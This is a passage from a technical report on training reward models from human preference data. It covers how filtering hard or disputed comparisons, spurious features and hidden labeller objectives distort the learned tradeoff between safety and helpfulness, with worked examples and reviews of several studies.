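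Such rules remove close calls, and many tradeoffs are close. In the two-weight example, the 9,500 dominance pairs have a reward gap of 4 and the 500 tradeoff pairs have a gap of 1. Suppose each labeller perceives the gap plus random noise, as in one derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, and reports the weakest preference whenever the perceived gap is below one point. Dropping those comparisons removes 4% of the dominance pairs and 38% of the tradeoff pairs. If the developer instead collects three labels per pair and keeps only the pairs with unanimous labels, this removes 5% of the dominance pairs and 59% of the tradeoff pairs.

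The stricter rule still leaves 205 tradeoff pairs, so it does less harm than it appears to. Requiring three labellers to agree multiplies the log-odds of every choice by three, so the fitted weights become (9, 3) instead of (3, 1), but their ratio, the exchange rate, is still 3. The reward model does become overconfident, and predicts that 95% of people would choose the safer response when 73% would. The rule does the most harm where tradeoff pairs were already rare. It can also shift the exchange rate if labellers differ in their values.

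The Anthropic comparisons are not easy to agree on, either. Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of labels, in a sample of about 320 comparisons that they suspect was harder than average. If both groups were equally reliable and erred independently, each picked the better response about 75% of the time, far below the 98% for a clear dominance pair. These data are uninformative about tradeoffs mainly because each worker judged one quality at a time.

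### Where labellers disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual labels behind two datasets to find out what people disagree about. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has three to five labellers per comparison. They counted a comparison as diverging if labellers preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. 39% of comparisons diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

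The researchers then read samples of the diverging comparisons and noted the causes, of which a comparison could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| A refusal against an answer | 5% | 4% |

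Most disputes are therefore about style, and when refusals are involved, labellers disagree more about how to refuse than about whether to. One MultiPref prompt asked for game concepts in which the player overthrows the US government. One response refused and the other complied, and labellers disagreed about which was better. Taken at face value, the last row implies about 200 contested comparisons of this kind in MultiPref and just over 100 in HelpSteer2. These figures are rough because the samples contained at most 150 comparisons per dataset. But they are small enough that a rule that drops comparisons on which labellers disagree, aimed mostly at disputes over length, could remove much of the data's information about refusals.

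Even when contested comparisons stay in the training data, a reward model can score one response well above the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the average gap between its scores for the two responses. The gap was 1.57 points where labellers agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they agreed on a tie, 1.22 where they diverged, and 1.34 where some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A reward model can therefore give a fairly firm score to a refusal that divided labellers.

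People also disagree with themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs of very similar items that the same person rated on a 100-point scale, and counts a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differ by 15 points or more. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 35.7% of 673 pairs were inconsistent.

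The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because four of its seven pairs of prompts differ in ways that ought to change the rating. On the other three pairs, where both prompts mean the same thing, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points, which is still a lot. One person gave 100 to a request to sabotage a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the labels systematically. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Their data are ratings of single items rather than comparisons, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. If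 that's right, labels are more reliable on dominance pairs than on tradeoffs, so almost any filter for label quality will favour dominance pairs.

### The dispute over hard comparisons

Researchers disagree about whether a developer should remove hard comparisons or seek them out. Much of the evidence comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses an implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. The implicit reward measures how much more likely training has made a response. The gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses serves as the score difference.

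Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* for removing hard comparisons. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other half. They did this for three random splits and counted a comparison as hard if its average loss was high. Four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters all did better when trained on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or the easiest 60% of a smaller dataset from Argilla. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, training on the easy half of UltraFeedback raised one model's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% and another's from 15.5% to 25.3%.

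Gao and colleagues conclude that hard examples exceed the model's capacity, because they found that the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. They also argue that wrong labels are not the main problem, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of comparisons did not help. This second test is weak, because reversing a whole block also makes the right labels wrong, so it helps only if more than half were wrong to begin with. Their own examples of the very hardest comparisons include a request to add punctuation, where the preferred response rambles about the scenery and the rejected one simply adds the punctuation.

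The filter also hurt one model's maths performance, which win rates did not show. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.5% with the filtered data, and recovered to 28.6% when Gao and colleagues put back another tenth of the comparisons. They attribute the drop partly to answer formatting and partly to the loss of maths examples, many of which were hard. Such a filter could also remove examples of tradeoffs between safety and helpfulness without the loss showing in win rates.

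Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached a similar conclusion on the Anthropic data. They trained a reward model, computed the score gap for every comparison and retrained on the comparisons with the largest gaps. Keeping 40% to 60% of the comparisons gave the best results. With a Llama 2 policy, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the dataset's preferred responses 89.8% of the time, up from 80.1% with all the data. A Mistral policy rose from 64.3% to 75.0%. Helpfulness and harmlessness both improved, but they were tested on separate prompts, so the test did not cover conflicts between them. The reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed. Lin and colleagues report higher "calibrated accuracy", but they compute it from the model's own predicted probabilities, so it can rise just because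 the model has become more confident.

They also asked GPT-4 to label 512 of the comparisons 12 times each. It matched the original label 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest gaps. The original labels in the smallest-gap fifth may be mostly noise. The disagreement could also arise because the researchers asked GPT-4 to consider both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas each crowdworker had considered only one. Where the two conflict, the labels would differ even if everybody had judged carefully.

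Qi and colleagues recommend the opposite, keeping the hard comparisons. They used an already trained DPO model to compute the implicit reward gap for each comparison and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps. Across four datasets, reward models trained on this hard tenth scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on the RewardBench benchmark than those trained on a random tenth. Compared with training on the full data, they scored higher for one dataset and 0.4 to 2.2 points lower for the other three. Safety accuracy was 1.4 to 4.3 points higher than with the full data for all four datasets, but reasoning accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.4% for one of them. For the Anthropic data, the hard tenth reached 70.5%, compared with 71.1% for the full data and 68.0% for a random tenth.

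Qi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that small gaps produce larger training steps. The size of a DPO step is proportional to σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the gap and β is a constant. As Δ rises from zero, this factor falls from one half towards zero, so easy comparisons contribute little. But they rank comparisons by the signed gap, and the factor rises towards one as Δ becomes more negative. The comparisons at the top of their list are therefore those where the model firmly disagrees with the label.

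This sharpens the conflict with Gao and colleagues. Their loss is −log σ(Δ), with the constant folded into the gap, so it is highest where the signed gap is lowest. Given the same models, the two methods would put all comparisons in the same order. One method then discards the hard end and the other keeps only that end, yet on UltraFeedback both papers report better policies than they got from the full data. The papers used different models to compute the gaps and different starting points for training, and neither isolates which difference matters.

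Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, take a position in between. They measured difficulty by the gap between AI models' ratings of the two responses. When they trained with DPO on three sets of 5,000 comparisons, results were worse for the sets with smaller gaps. One likely reason is specific to DPO, which can make both responses less probable when they are nearly alike. So they applied DPO only to the easier comparisons, then trained the model to imitate the preferred response in the 7,387 hardest. A Llama 3 policy's win rate rose from 16.8% to 36.7% on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 20.4% to 16.6% on the Arena-Hard benchmark. When they used imitation on about half the data, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped to 2.6%.

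The hard comparisons were useful here as examples of good writing. Imitation trains only on the preferred response, so it doesn't use the preference between the two responses. A reward model can't be trained this way because that preference is all it has to learn from.

### Three kinds of hard comparison

| Study | What "hard" means | What the researchers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss under models trained on the other half of the data | Remove the hardest 40% to 50% |
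| Lin and colleagues | Small score gap, whichever response leads | Remove 40% to 60% |
| Qi and colleagues | Low or negative gap under an outside model | Keep only the hardest 10% |
| Pang and colleagues | Small difference between AI ratings | Imitate the preferred response |

None of these measures separates safety from helpfulness, so none can distinguish a tradeoff from a subtle difference or a wrong label. The tradeoff pairs in the two-weight example have a reward gap of 1, but so does a dominance pair in which one response is better by only a quarter of a unit on both qualities. A tradeoff pair in which one response is safer by 3 units and less helpful by 1 has a gap of 8, which makes it easier than an ordinary dominance pair.

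Worse, a filter inherits the mistakes of the model that computes the gaps. In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons with 500 tradeoff pairs, suppose the filtering model has learned equal weights, (2, 2). Labellers chose the safer response in 366 of the tradeoff pairs. The filtering model scores the other response higher in all 366, so those labels look like errors. Only the 171 mislabelled dominance pairs look worse.

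Removing the 5% of pairs with the highest loss, compared with the 40% to 50% that Gao and colleagues remove, deletes those 171 errors but also 329 of the 366 correct judgements in favour of safety. The safer response then wins 22% of the remaining tradeoff pairs, down from 73%, so the labels left on those pairs mostly agree with the filtering model's mistake. Removing the 5% with the smallest absolute gaps, as Lin and colleagues would, deletes all 500 tradeoff pairs and keeps the 171 errors, and would do so even if the filtering model had the right weights.

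Keeping only the hardest 10% causes a different problem. It keeps every tradeoff pair, raising their share from 5% to 50%, but it also keeps all 171 wrong labels and only 329 correct dominance pairs. A fit to these 1,000 comparisons gives safety a weight of about 0.8 and helpfulness a weight slightly below zero. Real data have a range of gaps instead of two, so the effects would be less stark, but the example suggests how a hard subset could improve accuracy on safety while damaging something else.

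New labels can help distinguish some of these cases. If five new people judge a dominance pair that someone mislabelled, most will almost certainly choose the better response. New labellers will still disagree about both close tradeoffs and subtle differences, and we can only distinguish those two cases with separate ratings like those used for the count.

### Can a model learn the hard cases from easy ones?

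A developer might reply that a capable model doesn't need hard examples, and there is some evidence for this outside preference data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on hard questions from several benchmarks after showing it either easy or hard examples in the prompt. The choice made no difference on ARC (school science) or MMLU (many academic subjects). On GSM8K, easy examples helped less than hard ones on hard problems, but just as much across all problems. The proposed explanation is that the model acquired the knowledge in pretraining, and a few easy examples are enough to draw it out.

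*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports less encouraging results from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Training on all the problems gave the best overall results, while models trained on only easy or only hard problems did worse on the other kind. Reinforcement learning on hard problems alone also did worse than on easy ones or on the full set, so training only on hard cases does not solve the problem either.

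Both papers concern questions with a right answer, where the same rules settle the easy cases and the hard ones, as long multiplication uses the same arithmetic as short multiplication. Dominance pairs teach a reward model what safety and helpfulness look like. That knowledge should carry over to tradeoffs, but it doesn't determine the exchange rate between the two. A large language model may have picked up a sensible rate in pretraining from the advice, rules and arguments people have written, and training on dominance pairs might bring it out, though that rate could still be far from the labellers'.

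## When more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more comparisons sometimes improves a reward model's estimate of the exchange rate between safety and helpfulness. In the earlier example with five tradeoff pairs, ten times as many comparisons would include about 50, which would give a much more precise estimate. But if the source never produces tradeoff pairs, or if something other than safety and helpfulness influences the labels, more comparisons of the same kind will make the reward model more confident without correcting its error.

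### Error that shrinks and error that stays

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between error that more data removes and error that remains. The paper mainly analyses DPO, but the same formulas apply to a reward model when scores are weighted sums of features.

Let θ̂ be the weights fitted to n training comparisons, θ_P the weights that unlimited comparisons from the same source would give, and θ_Q the best weights for the comparisons the model will face in use. Write J(θ) for the average log-probability that weights θ give to the labels in use. The cost of using the fitted weights is J(θ_Q) − J(θ̂), which is the sum of two terms:

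shift term = J(θ_Q) − J(θ_P)

estimation term = J(θ_P) − J(θ̂).

The estimation term exists because the sample is finite. Moya and colleagues prove a bound on it that falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling n roughly halves the bound. The shift term does not depend on n. It is zero if the weights learned from unlimited training data also perform best when the model is used, so its size depends on what those weights are.

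### How a spurious feature gains weight

Moya and colleagues divide features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones. They assume that changing only the spurious features would not change people's preferences. For each comparison, let Δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The analysis depends on only two summaries of the data, the average μ of Δ and the second-moment matrix Σ. Σ is the average of the outer product ΔΔᵀ and shows how much the features vary and how they vary together.

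If score differences are small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is then

−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ,

where β is a scaling constant that equals 1 for a reward model. When training starts from zero weights, only the first term matters, so any feature that is more common in preferred responses gains weight immediately. Training settles where the slope is zero:

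Σθ = (2/β) μ.

Take one causal feature and one spurious feature, scaled so that the average squared difference in each is 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences, which here is close to their correlation. The spurious weight is

θ_s = (2/β) × (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

The μ_s term is *mean spurious bias*, which arises when preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average. The ρμ_c term is *correlation leakage*, which gives weight to a spurious feature because it varies with the causal one. With β = 1 and μ_c = 0.1, the spurious weight is 0.16 when μ_s = 0.08 and ρ = 0, and −0.44 when μ_s = 0 and ρ = 0.8.

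Moya and colleagues prove that if either μ_s or ρ is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible μ and Σ. This weight is harmless as long as the spurious feature behaves as it did in training. If longer answers stop being better, for example, the average log-probability changes by about (β/2) θ_s times the change in μ_s.

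### When the two channels cancel

The theorem treats μ and Σ as if they could take any values independently. They can't if the labels come from a Bradley-Terry model that depends only on the causal features. Let w be the labellers' true weights, which are zero for every spurious feature. As before, d is the first response's features minus the second's, but ℓ is now +1 if the labeller picks the first and −1 otherwise, so that Δ = ℓd. The labeller picks the first response with probability σ(β w · d), so the average of ℓ for a given d is

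E[ℓ | d] = 2σ(β w · d) − 1 ≈ (β/2) w · d.

Multiplying by d and averaging over all comparisons gives

μ = E[ℓd] ≈ (β/2) E[d dᵀ] w = (β/2) Σw.

The last step holds because ℓ² = 1, so d dᵀ = ΔΔᵀ. Substituting this μ into Σθ = (2/β) μ gives Σθ = Σw. If Σ is invertible, then θ = w and the spurious weights are zero.

For example, suppose the true causal weight is 0.2 and the correlation is 0.8. Then μ_c = 0.1 and μ_s = 0.08. Mean spurious bias contributes 0.44 to the spurious weight and leakage contributes −0.44, which cancel. The spurious feature is more common in preferred responses only as much as its correlation with the causal feature predicts, and the fit accounts for that.

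The result also holds without the straight-line approximation. For score differences of any size, the expected slope is −β E[(σ(β w · d) − σ(β θ · d)) d], which is zero at θ = w. Correlation alone is therefore not enough to cause lasting reliance on a spurious feature.

In an appendix, Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious weight vanishes under "exact cancellation", but they treat this as a rare coincidence. They correctly note that their theory doesn't require Bradley-Terry labellers, but they don't mention that such labellers always produce the cancellation when they ignore the spurious features.

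A post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), makes a stronger claim, that spurious features get nonzero weight even with unlimited data and labels that never favor the worse response, provided that scores are linear and score differences stay small. These assumptions conflict. If the better response always wins and a linear score can express what makes it better, larger weights always fit the labels better, so the score differences keep growing. Early stopping or a penalty could keep them small, but then at least part of any remaining spurious weight would come from the stopping or the penalty.

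### What keeps the weight above zero

A reward model keeps relying on spurious features as data of the same kind is added only if those features help predict the labels even after accounting for the causal features, the model has the wrong form, or the comparisons never separate the two kinds of feature. The experiments by Moya and colleagues include several of these cases.

| Experiment | What the labels depend on | Expected spurious weight with unlimited data |
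|---|---|---|
| Linear model, labellers use all features | Causal and spurious features | Nonzero, because labellers reward the spurious features |
| Linear model without labellers | Nothing; the researchers set μ and Σ directly | Nonzero for almost any choice |
| Linear models, correlated features | Causal features only | Zero, unless something restricts the fit |
| Neural network | True quality, which the causal features measure with noise | Nonzero |
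| Five fixed items | Causal features only | Undetermined, because one causal feature and the spurious one always change together |

The linear models with causal-only labels directly test the derivation. In one experiment, the spurious weights rose above their predicted size, then fell, but were still above it after 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score differences that became too large for the approximation. Unfinished training could produce the same pattern, because the spurious weight rises at first with μ_s and falls only later, as the causal weight grows.

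In another experiment where labels depended only on the causal features, the correlation was 0.75 in training and reversed in the test. Test accuracy stayed just below chance with up to 50,000 training comparisons, whereas an unrestricted fit should have become as accurate on this test as on ordinary data. The researchers limited the length of the weight vector to 1, which can leave some weight on correlated spurious features. But if both kinds of feature vary equally, even a very tight limit should leave accuracy above chance. The result therefore seems to depend on other settings, perhaps the features' scales, which the paper specifies only in its code.

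The neural network experiment is more relevant to real reward models. Each response has a hidden quality that determines the labels, and the causal features are noisy readings of it. One of the spurious features, a shortcut, tracks quality much more closely than the causal features do. Suppose a model's inputs are one causal reading with a correlation of 0.71 with quality and one spurious feature with a correlation of 0.9, and everything is normally distributed. Ranking by the causal reading alone gets 75% of pairs right. The best combination of the two gets 87% right, with a weight of 0.16 on the causal reading and 0.76 on the spurious feature. If the spurious correlation reverses, the same combination gets only about 20% right.

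In the experiment, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. The network was using the best evidence it had. A language model may likewise measure an answer's length exactly but estimate its correctness poorly. Length can then help predict the labels even if no labeller cares about it. More comparisons would not solve this, but a model that estimated correctness better should rely less on length.

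A reward model with the wrong form can also put weight on a spurious feature that labellers ignore. Suppose the better response leads by 1 or 3 units on the causal feature, equally often, and labellers choose it 55% of the time at either lead. At both leads, the spurious feature is one unit higher in the better response in 90% of pairs and one unit lower in the rest. With unlimited data, the fitted weights are 0.059 for the causal feature and 0.066 for the spurious one. The model's form assumes that choices become more consistent as the lead grows, but these labellers are equally consistent at both leads. The spurious feature helps predict their choices because it usually shows which response is better without reflecting by how much. The fitted model therefore misranks pairs where the better response leads by 1 but has less of the spurious feature.

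The experiment with five fixed items has the same problem as the earlier example with only (1, 1) pairs, so repeating the same comparisons cannot help.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to choose between hotels, using data in which spurious details such as lobby size tracked true value almost perfectly. The model chose correctly 92% of the time in ordinary tests, but 64% of the time when the correlation was reversed. They conclude that more data alone doesn't fix this, but they tested only one size of ordinary training set, 5,000 comparisons. Strong correlation can slow learning without preventing it. If one genuine feature and one spurious feature have a correlation of 0.99, separating their weights takes 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, times as many comparisons as it would if they were uncorrelated. For separating the weights, 5,000 comparisons therefore provide about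 as much information as 100 uncorrelated ones, so the hotel result may be partly due to estimation error.

### One score for two objectives

Labels can also depend on information missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, mood, or objective. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*. When developers combine helpfulness and harmlessness labels without recording which is which, the reward model has to represent both with a single score.

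Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on unlimited data ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule, if every pair of responses appears equally often and the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda count is the average share of labels it wins against each response in the pool, counting half a win against itself. The scores follow this ranking because, apart from the effect of any penalty, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the correct number of wins for each response. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must get the higher score.

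Consider again the tenant who asks how to pick a lock. Suppose the pool contains the careful partial answer, the full answer, and a careless full answer that garbles some steps and adds tips on avoiding detection. Harmlessness labellers rank them partial, full, careless. Helpfulness labellers rank them full, careless, partial. If 60% of the labels on every pair come from harmlessness labellers, the results are:

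| Response | Wins against partial | Wins against full | Wins against careless | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Full answer | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| Careless full answer | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

The reward model ranks the full answer first, then the partial answer, then the careless one. Neither group wants that order, and the partial answer wins 60% of labels against each alternative. The fitted scores give the full answer a 58% chance of beating the partial answer, but it wins only 40% of those labels. Without the careless answer, the model would rank the partial answer first.

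The full answer ranks above the partial answer because it wins an easy comparison that both groups label the same way. If that comparison appears 20 times as often as each of the others, the ranking is no longer exactly a Borda count, but the error gets worse, and the model predicts that the full answer beats the partial answer 75% of the time. Easy comparisons can therefore change the ranking of a tradeoff pair even when the data contain many labels on that pair.

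Following the majority is not always right either, because a minority may care much more about the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where the majority preference matches the ranking by average benefit but the Borda count does not. Response A beats B and C 60% of the time each, but B beats C 90% of the time, so B has a higher Borda count than A, 0.60 against 0.57.

In general, even unlimited comparisons can't show which response has the greater average benefit. Suppose half the labellers value the full answer 3 points above the partial one and half value it 1 point below. The labels split evenly, and the average favours the full answer by 1. If the values are instead 1 point above and 3 points below, the labels still split evenly, but the average favours the partial answer by 1. Hidden context is harmless if it adds independent noise of the same ordinary kind to every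 response, because the Borda count then gives the same ranking as average benefit.

To test the effect on language data, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

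However, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the comparisons under the opposite objective, because reward models trained on the original labels had learned to infer the objective from the type of prompt. The experiment supports the account of what happens when the objective is truly hidden, but it overstates how hidden the objective was in the original data.

### Reading a learning curve

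To find out whether more data would help, a developer can train the reward model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the comparisons. The developer should then plot, at each size, accuracy on tradeoff pairs or on pairs where a suspected spurious feature favours the worse response, rather than aggregate accuracy, which is of little use here. People should label the test pairs afresh, weighing safety and helpfulness together, because held-out labels from the original source have the same faults as the training labels.

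| Accuracy on the test pairs as training data grow | Models trained on different random samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Disagree often, but less as the samples grow | Too little data |
| Levels off near the rate at which new labellers agree with the test labels | Mostly agree | The remaining errors are mostly label noise |
| Levels off well below that rate, or falls | Make the same mistakes | A fault in the data source or the form of the model |

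The neural network of Moya and colleagues fits the last row. Its training set grew 64-fold, which should cut the estimation error in fitted weights to about an eighth, yet accuracy stayed near 25%. Random noise in the test labels can't explain accuracy below 50%. It could explain a plateau above 50%, so in that case the developer needs to know how often new labellers agree with the test labels. In the two-weight example, even the true weights match only 73% of the labels on tradeoff pairs.

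If accuracy is much higher on the training comparisons than on held-out comparisons from the same source, the model has too little data or is memorising noise. Hidden context also causes errors on the training comparisons, because no single set of scores can match both objectives. A spurious feature that helps predict the labels is harder to notice, because accuracy can be high on both the training and held-out comparisons and low only on the fresh test pairs.

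A flat curve can also mean that training stopped too early or that strong correlation is making progress too slow to see. The developer should first train longer on the same data, then add a few hundred tradeoff pairs from the original labellers without changing the other comparisons. If accuracy on the test pairs jumps, the original data had too few tradeoffs. If it barely moves, the developer should next check what those labellers were judging.

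## Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness data

Researchers can use two public datasets to control what the labels depend on, then test reward models on kinds of comparison missing from the training data. They can generate labels from UltraFeedback's separate ratings by any rule, and sort Anthropic's comparisons by each labeller's objective.

### Two qualities that rise and fall together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar designed their experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following so that faulty labels could not explain the results. They used one fixed formula to label every comparison, choosing at random when two responses tied. The training sets therefore all weighed truthfulness against instruction-following in the same way, and differed only in the correlation between the two qualities.

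Each training set had 15,000 comparisons. The reward model's input did not include the ratings. A frozen copy of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, turned each prompt and response into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and a small neural network learned to score the embeddings. For each training set, the researchers trained the network three times, each with a different random seed. They tested it on new comparisons with the same correlation as the training set, and on conflicts, where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

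| Correlation in the training set | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The row for 0.6 is closest to what a developer would get from the unaltered data. In that row, the accuracy a developer would normally measure is 8.1 points higher than the accuracy on conflicts.

The middle column falls so little partly because the test contains fewer conflicts as the reward model gets worse at them. Conflicts fall from half of the test comparisons in the first row to about 14% in the last, by the formula for normally distributed differences, and this hides much of the model's decline. The right-hand column contains only conflicts, so its rows are comparable.

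In these conflicts, instruction-following has three times the weight, so it decides the label unless the lead in truthfulness is at least three times as large as the lead in instruction-following, which should be uncommon with ratings from 0 to 5. A reward model that ignored truthfulness would have matched most of the labels, while one that weighted the two qualities equally would have matched only about half. Some of the shortfall is unrelated to correlation, since the network got only 69.3% right in the best case, with almost no label noise. But the further drop from 64.5% to 57.8% came from changing the correlation alone.

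Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the drop to too little evidence about the weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because 14% of 15,000 comparisons is still about 2,100 conflicts, and 56 tradeoff pairs were enough for a fairly precise estimate in the two-weight example. The two-weight model received the safety and helpfulness values directly, whereas the network had to learn truthfulness and instruction-following from embeddings. It could reduce its loss without separating them when they nearly always rose together. Every training set was the same size, so the experiment does not show how much additional data would help.

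### Tying the objective to the type of prompt

Anthropic's data lack helpfulness labels on provocative prompts and harmlessness labels on ordinary ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to create the missing kinds of label, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this extended dataset to study the effect of the gap.

Call a comparison *matched* if its objective is the one that goes with its type of prompt in the original data, and *mismatched* otherwise. The parameter ρ is the share of training comparisons that are matched:

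ρ = P(prompt type = objective).

Objective and prompt type are completely tied at ρ = 1, as in the original data, and independent at ρ = 0.5. The researchers made six training sets of 30,000 comparisons with ρ between 0.5 and 1, each with equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They gave the reward models the objective but not the prompt type.

They compared three designs, all of which scored embeddings from the frozen Llama model:

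- The *base* model adds the objective to the embedding as one extra number, and a single network computes the score.
- The *multihead* model has a shared network that turns the embedding into an internal representation without access to the objective. Two separate output networks, called heads, then compute a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from that representation.
- The *adversarial* model adds an opponent to the multihead design. The opponent is a small network trained to predict the objective from the internal representation, while the shared network is trained to make that prediction fail.

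The shared network and the heads of the adversarial model minimise

preference loss − λ × opponent's loss,

with λ set to 1, while the opponent minimises its own loss. When objective and prompt type are closely tied, the opponent can predict the objective by recognising the type of prompt. Training against it should therefore remove information about prompt type from the representation.

The table gives accuracy on new comparisons, averaged over five training runs.

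| ρ | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
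| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

At ρ = 1, all three designs score just below 55% on mismatched comparisons, and even this may overstate what they learned about the missing combinations. A model that ignored the stated objective and judged purely by prompt type, with 68.4% accuracy on matched comparisons, would get about 54% of the mismatched ones right. This assumes that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels on a comparison agree 60% of the time and that the model's errors are unrelated to whether they agree.

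A developer could easily miss this. On held-out comparisons with the same mix as the training data, the adversarial model would score 68.4% at ρ = 1, 67.5% at ρ = 0.9 and 65.0% at ρ = 0.5. Someone who chose a dataset by held-out accuracy would pick the one with no mismatched comparisons.

A small number of mismatched comparisons can help substantially, depending on the model's design. Moving from ρ = 1 to ρ = 0.9 replaces 3,000 of the 30,000 training comparisons with mismatched ones. This raises the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched comparisons by 5.4 points, more than half the gain from moving to ρ = 0.5. The base model gains only one point. It had mostly memorised the mismatched comparisons, with 73.7% accuracy on those in the training set and 55.9% on new ones.

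The adversarial design doesn't make up for the missing data, since at ρ = 1 it does slightly worse on mismatched comparisons than either of the other designs. Its advantage over the multihead model is largest at ρ = 0.8 and 0.9, at about 2.7 points. The advantage is still 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5, where prompt type gives no information about the objective, so a little of the benefit probably comes from a general reduction in overfitting.

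Removing information about prompt type could also make the reward model less accurate, because the right score depends on whether a request is dangerous, and the provocative prompts in these data are mostly the dangerous ones. The experiment scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so it does not test whether the adversarial model can still identify when a refusal is the better response overall.

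The source of the labels is also confounded with the type of comparison, because people labelled the matched comparisons and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones. As ρ falls, the reward model sees more combinations of prompt and objective, but it also trains on more GPT-3.5 labels and can learn patterns specific to those labels. Some of the improvement on mismatched comparisons may therefore come from learning to predict a different labeller. Measuring how much would require human labels for both groups.

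### Mixing the two objectives in 2022

In the original study of these data, Bai and colleagues asked what mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons a reward model needs. They varied the mix in steps of 10%, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, and kept the total at 42,000 comparisons. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. Unlike the models of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, these reward models gave each response one score and did not receive the labeller's objective.

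Reward models trained on only one objective scored far below chance on the other. Those trained on both kinds of data did well on both tests, and the larger ones did better and were less sensitive to the proportions. The larger models' average accuracy rose steeply when the mix first included some of the second objective, then stayed fairly flat. The first step away from a pure dataset supplied 4,200 comparisons for the second objective, which seem to have been enough for a large model to learn most of what it needed for the tests.

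The same pattern appeared when Bai and colleagues changed the weights in the training loss instead of the data:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss.

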